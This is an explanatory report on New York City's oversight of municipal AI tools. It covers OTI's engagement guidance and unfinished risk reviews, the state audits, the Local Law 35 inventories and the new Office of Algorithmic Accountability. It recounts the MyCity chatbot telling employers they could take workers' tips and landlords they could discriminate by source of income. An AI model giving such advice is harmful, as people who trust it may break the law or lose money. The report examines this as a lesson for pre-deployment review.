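Action 3.4 produced a document but was delayed. In the plan, OTI promised to write initial guidance by October 2024 on how agencies should involve the public in their AI projects. When that date came, OTI marked the action as in progress, without comment. A year later, it listed the "creation of new guidance" among its successes but still marked the action as in progress because it had not published the guidance, which it expected to do "imminently".

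OTI's public engagement guidance took effect on 15 December 2025, 14 months after the deadline, and is on the city's website. If no other action's status label has changed, the guidance brings the number of completed actions to 28.

The 17-page document is practical. OTI distinguishes engagement, which is any dialogue with residents about a project, from participation, in which residents share in the decisions, particularly early on. It advises agencies to seek public input at one or more stages whenever a use of AI could affect people's human or civil rights. The stages are:

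- **Before choosing AI.** Residents can help to define the problem and say whether an AI tool is an acceptable answer to it.
- **While buying or building.** They can comment on how the agency will choose a vendor, on the contract terms, or on how well a model performs in tests.
- **Once the tool is running.** They can help to choose what the agency measures, and point out decisions that look wrong and need an appeal.

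OTI also says that requests for written comments tend to attract experts and campaigners, and that public meetings are better for giving out information than for collecting it. Surveys reach many people, while focus groups and resident panels suit small, representative groups. Agencies may need to pay for childcare, transport or participants' time, and OTI points them to a pilot fund that supplies gift cards for residents who take part in design research. It also asks agencies to consider consulting city workers whose jobs a tool might change or eliminate.

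The city's MyCity chatbot, meant to help people start and run businesses, told employers they could take workers' tips and told landlords they could discriminate by source of income, according to Route Fifty. Officials said in 2024 that they had fixed those errors. Tenants and restaurant workers might have caught them if the city had asked them to test the chatbot before its release. OTI's revised generative AI guidance, published two weeks after the engagement guidance, gives releasing a chatbot without consulting its likely users as an example of poor practice.

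If Children's Services were planning its severe-harm model today, the model would be a priority for consultation because it meets OTI's definition of material impact. Before building it, the agency might ask parents who had been investigated, and the caseworkers who conduct investigations, which past records give a misleading picture of a family. It could then bring some of them back to discuss test results, including whether the model ranked some kinds of family too high. Finally, the agency should tell them what it had learned and how it would use the findings.

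But Children's Services could also skip public engagement, because OTI writes that it is not "necessary or feasible in every case" and leaves the choice to the agency. That discretion is sensible for a tool that sorts internal email, but it also covers a model that helps decide which child abuse investigations get a second look. OTI does not ask agencies to report whether they consulted anyone, so it has no routine way of knowing how many follow its advice.

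## Risk review of agency projects and what outsiders found, 2024 to 2026

The steering committee does not look at individual tools, and OTI does not check whether agencies follow its guidance. The plan assigned the review of tools to two other actions. Under action 1.6, OTI was to start developing a risk assessment and review process by October 2024 for agencies' existing and proposed AI projects. Under action 1.8, it was to start monitoring tools in operation by October 2025. In the plan, the city warned that AI could cause "serious bias, disparate impacts, and active harms" and that its workings are not always visible.

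A tool needs both kinds of check because it can change after it passes a review. Children's Services began using its severe-harm model in 2018 and retrained it in 2025, partly because changes in policy and practice had made the older data less representative, according to OTI. It also extended the model to families on a separate child protection track called CARES.

### Four drafts and the unnamed pilots

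In its October 2025 progress report, OTI said it had drafted four risk documents and piloted them with "several agency AI projects". It gave little more than their names, but these suggest what each is for:

- **Risk taxonomy:** a common list of the kinds of harm that a tool might cause.
- **Risk assessment policy:** rules on which projects need an assessment and what it should cover.
- **Risk review process:** the steps for examining a project and deciding what to do about its risks.
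- **Risk monitoring process:** checks on a tool after an agency has put it into use.

OTI did not name the pilot projects or report any results, so outsiders can't tell whether it tried the drafts on a model that affects child abuse investigations or on a low-risk tool such as captioning. They also can't tell whether any agency changed or dropped a project as a result.

The drafts also seem to be unpublished. They were not among the documents OTI issued in December 2025, and state auditors found the risk process still in development in April 2026.

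The closest thing to a public account of OTI's method is an appendix to its latest Local Law 35 report. The appendix adapts definitions from an international risk management standard, which divides risk assessment into three steps: identifying a risk, analysing how serious it is, and evaluating whether it is acceptable. The agency can then reduce the risk and should keep monitoring it. OTI wrote the appendix to help agencies classify their tools, and the four drafts may not follow it, but the steps show what a review of the severe-harm model could involve.

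The reviewers would first examine the model's possible errors. Children's Services defines severe harm as an allegation of physical or sexual abuse that its investigators substantiate within 24 months. The model can't learn from abuse that nobody reported or that investigators failed to confirm. It also relies on a family's past contact with the child welfare system, so it could rank a family as higher risk because the agency has watched that family more closely.

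Next, they would measure how often these errors occur. Children's Services tested the model on about 205,000 past observations, a fifth of its data. The agency states that no family appears in both the training data and the test data for two of its newer models, but it doesn't mention this precaution in its entry for the severe-harm model. If some families appear in both sets, the test may overstate how well the model works on new families. A reviewer could find out by asking the agency's analysts.

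Someone also has to decide whether the model's errors are tolerable. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see its scores, which limits the harm when it ranks a family too high. But a child ranked too low may miss a review that would have caught a mistake. One remedy would be to choose some of the 3,000 reviews at random, which would also show what the model was missing.

### The state's follow-up audit

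State Comptroller DiNapoli's office returned to the subject in a follow-up audit dated 27 August 2026, which describes the position in April. It found that OTI had "partially implemented" all three of the 2023 recommendations. According to Smart Cities Dive, OTI had yet to finish:

- requirements for approving AI tools;
- procedures to ensure the quality of data;
- monitoring of accuracy and bias;
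- a definition of acceptable AI use.

City & State reported that the auditors credited OTI for its definitions, its first generative AI guidance, the steering committee and its initial work on risk assessment. They repeatedly raised the concern that the system depends on agencies' willingness to cooperate. OTI carries out risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and relies on agencies to tell it which tools they use. DiNapoli added that the city had no complete inventory of AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for the public to raise concerns.

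The most serious of these weaknesses is probably that review is voluntary. Agencies that ask for help with a risk assessment are already worried about the risks. The agency that most needs one can decline, and may do so because it is in a hurry or sure that its tool works. Voluntary review is useful while OTI is testing its method, since agencies may be more candid with a reviewer who can't block their project. That is a good reason to run a pilot, but by April 2026 OTI had been working on the process for at least 18 months.

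The finding on acceptable use is more open to dispute, because OTI's December 2025 guidance gives staff examples of good and poor practice with generative AI. But the guidance does not cover predictive models like the one at Children's Services. The auditors also found that agencies still lacked a shared understanding of what counts as AI, two years after OTI adopted a definition. As a result, one agency may list a statistical model in the inventory that another regards as ordinary analysis.

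In a statement to City & State, OTI spokesperson Ray Legendre did not dispute the findings. He said the office appreciated the state's attention and was reviewing the recommendations. He pointed to the record number of tools in the March 2026 Local Law 35 report and said OTI would build on that work under Gelobter. The state government has not done better. DiNapoli reported in 2025 that it had no effective AI governance framework for its own agencies.

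### What the Local Law 35 lists show

The record that Legendre cited is real. OTI gives these figures for the four years under the law:

| Calendar year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) notes that New York is one of only a few cities to publish exactly which algorithms its agencies use. The entries have also become more informative. After four public sessions at Queens libraries in the summer of 2025, each with 10 to 30 people, OTI asked agencies how independently each tool operates and how often they use it. It also asked for fuller descriptions of the data and vendors.

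These improvements support OTI's decision to mark action 1.5, expanded public reporting, as "complete", but most of them came after that decision in October 2024. The latest list at the time covered 2023 and had 46 tools. The next list added only nine tools, and the number of agencies reporting any tools fell from 14 to 13. The largest increase and the new questions came in the list for 2025.

The 2025 list had 56 per cent more entries than the 2024 list, but the additions included both new uses of AI and older ones reported for the first time. The Office of the Comptroller, for example, first reported in 2025, and one of its two tools was Google Translate, which it had used since January 2014. The increase is therefore not a reliable measure of how fast AI use grew in city government.

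Of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025, 39 reported no tools. Many of the 39 are small boards that may well have none. The Department of Buildings also reported none. It had told the state's auditors in 2023 that it used no AI while allowing private facade inspectors to use it. Foard told the City Council in October 2024 that OTI had added 24 offices to the reporting process, including the Council itself (citymeetings.nyc, *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools*, 2024), but the Council is not among the 58.

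OTI does not independently verify an agency's report of zero tools. When Gutiérrez asked at the same hearing whether OTI double-checked the lists, Foard said it often worked with agencies to understand their submissions, but that agencies were legally required to identify the tools themselves and OTI asked them to certify the results (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024).

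In one entry, the city's public schools reported that a writing tool for teachers and students "currently" used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and that they had not updated the tool in 2025. The entry doesn't show whether the schools were still using such an old model or the description was out of date.

Even if agencies reported everything the law requires, the lists would not amount to a risk review. OTI asks agencies for 18 kinds of information about each tool, including its purpose, data and vendor, but not for error rates, bias tests or the results of risk assessments. The law also leaves out many internal uses. For example, OTI says an agency need not report a model that predicts which of its vehicles will break down, because the effect on the public is not material. That is reasonable for a transparency law, but it means the lists can never become the complete inventory DiNapoli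 wants.

### The MyCity chatbot

Without a required review, a city tool can reach the public with errors, as OTI's own MyCity business chatbot did. City Hall launched it with the Action Plan in October 2023, and it told employers and landlords they could do things that are illegal. Officials said in 2024 that they had fixed those answers.

The chatbot used an OpenAI language model, supplied through Microsoft, to write answers with links to city information. OTI classed it as "fully autonomous", meaning that no employee checked a reply before the user saw it. Correcting the answers reported in the press could not make the chatbot reliable, because the model writes a new answer each time and may respond differently when a user rephrases the question. In 2025, OTI added articles from 311, the city's information and complaints service, to the chatbot's content, which greatly increased the number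 of subjects on which it could make mistakes.

On 30 December 2025, the City Comptroller, an elected official independent of DiNapoli's office, published an audit of the wider MyCity system, which was supposed to let New Yorkers apply for city benefits and services in one place. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that OTI had created a shared technical platform and digitised an existing childcare application, but had "very little else to show" for more than four years and $100 million. That sum covers the whole programme, of which the chatbot was a small part. The audit also found that the chatbot gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

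A basic review before the launch could have found this kind of problem. Suppose city lawyers had written 200 questions with known answers, asked each one in several ways, and found that the chatbot got ten wrong. That 5 per cent error rate might be tolerable for questions about office opening hours, but it would be far too high for questions about wages or evictions, where a user who trusts a wrong answer may break the law or lose money. OTI could have limited the chatbot to safer subjects, or had it link to the official page on tips instead of summarising the law. It could then have repeated the test whenever it changed the model or added material.

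OTI had a conflict of interest because it developed the chatbot and was also responsible for developing the city's risk reviews. It reported eight tools of its own for 2025, including software that monitors live camera feeds and alerts staff when a person or vehicle enters a restricted area. Under a voluntary process run by OTI, the office would also decide whether to review these tools and then judge the results.

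OTI shut the chatbot down in February 2026, a month after Mamdani took office. The chatbot's entry in the city's public Local Law 35 list names its supplier, describes the data it used, and records the closure. The entry gives no reason for the closure and doesn't mention the chatbot's errors, including its illegal advice.

### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

The City Council had begun work on a compulsory system well before the chatbot closed. In February 2024 Gutiérrez introduced *Int. No. 199*, a bill to create an "office of algorithmic data integrity". As introduced, the bill would have required the office to assess tools before agencies deployed them, look for bias in tools already in use, and investigate discrimination complaints. The head of OTI's legal predecessor, in practice the CTO, would have set up the office in consultation with the commissioner of investigation, and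 the mayor would have appointed its director.

OTI objected to the bill at the October 2024 hearing. Foard said it might "unintentionally dismantle" the work on action 1.6 and OTI's staffing for Local Law 35 reports, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024). OTI also argued that the office would take over some duties of the city's Commission on Human Rights, which investigates discrimination.

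The concern about duplication was reasonable at the time. Two offices with different forms and standards could have slowed agencies down without making their tools safer, and a resident with a discrimination complaint might not have known where to take it. But the first objection depended on OTI producing a working process of its own. Eighteen months later, the state's auditors found that the process was still unfinished and voluntary, so the Council's case for putting the duty into law looks stronger now than in 2024.

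The Council passed the bill on 25 November 2025 by 48 votes to none, as part of a three-bill package called the GUARD Act. City & State (2025) counted it as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of algorithms. intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025*, on a website that tracks Council legislation, lists the three resulting laws:

- **Local Law 188** creates the Office of Algorithmic Accountability.
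- **Local Law 193** provides for basic compliance standards for agencies' use of AI. Its sponsor, Julie Menin, has since become Speaker of the Council.
- **Local Law 195** requires a list of the AI systems that the office has assessed.

The office must analyse the tools that agencies use and assess the risks of new ones before deployment. It must also let the public comment on specific tools, set up a complaints procedure, and give the mayor and the Council a summary of its assessments. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), it can also take "corrective action", a power the original bill didn't include. It's unclear from the intro.nyc summary whether this includes ordering an agency to stop using a tool, which would greatly affect how seriously agencies take the office.

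In a statement published by the New York City Council (2025), Gutiérrez said that agencies had been left with "no standards, no oversight, and no real guidance". This is close to the truth about oversight but overstated overall, since OTI had issued guidance on generative AI in March 2024. In the Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025), the sponsor describes the office as independent and says that Local Law 35 and future AI programmes will "fit into" it. If so, the office would take over much of the work that the plan gave to OTI.

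The city was due to create the office by June 2026. In July, City Hall told City & State that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions. By the end of August, the city had announced nothing further about the office. Six people would be a small staff for these duties. The latest list has 86 tools, or about 14 for each employee, and the office would also have to review new projects and answer complaints. It would probably have to start with the few tools that can do the most harm, and a finished version of OTI's risk taxonomy would help it choose them.

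### What Mamdani and Gelobter have kept, changed or left open

Mamdani has kept most of the arrangements he inherited. He left OTI's founding order in force, and OTI published the Local Law 35 report on time in March 2026. Most existing uses of AI appear to have continued. Mamdani also brought in Gelobter, a computer scientist, as CTO early in the year, and City Hall hired Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer who had worked on privacy and AI at Mastercard, as a senior adviser on technology. City & State reported that Richardson is the link between OTI and the deputy mayor for operations.

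The mayor's priority seems to be building ordinary digital services in-house. In July 2026, Mamdani and Gelobter announced five teams of technologists to work alongside agencies (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"*, 2026). The first team's job was to build an online portal for complaints under new rules that make subscriptions easier to cancel. The city still had no such portal for complaints about its algorithms.

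Press accounts of the mayor's attitude to AI differ in emphasis. *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (McDonough, 2026) called him personally "AI-avoidant" and described pressure on him both to expand and to restrict its use. *Mamdani's Embrace of In-House Tech Has Little Room for AI* (Short, 2026) linked the administration's caution partly to fear of job losses. Neither attitude is a policy that an agency could follow when buying a tool.

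The administration has been much firmer about schools. Under a policy announced in September 2026, all technology tools in the city's public schools will undergo an "exhaustive review", and the schools will bar any that are not "mission-critical to learning". The review covers vendors' safety and transparency, ethics, and evidence that a tool helps students learn, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The test is specific to education and would not suit a child protection model. But unlike OTI's process in April, the policy requires a review of every tool and bars any that fail.

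The main decisions for other agencies are still open. Neither Mamdani nor Gelobter appears to have formally readopted, replaced or withdrawn the Action Plan. They have also not said publicly whether OTI will finish its four risk documents or hand them to the Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which the law now requires to do much of the same work. In September 2026, the office of Public Advocate Jumaane Williams, who is also elected citywide, published *Artificially Inevitable*, which called for stronger guardrails on AI. The first list of tools to cover Mamdani's time in office is due by 31 March 2027.
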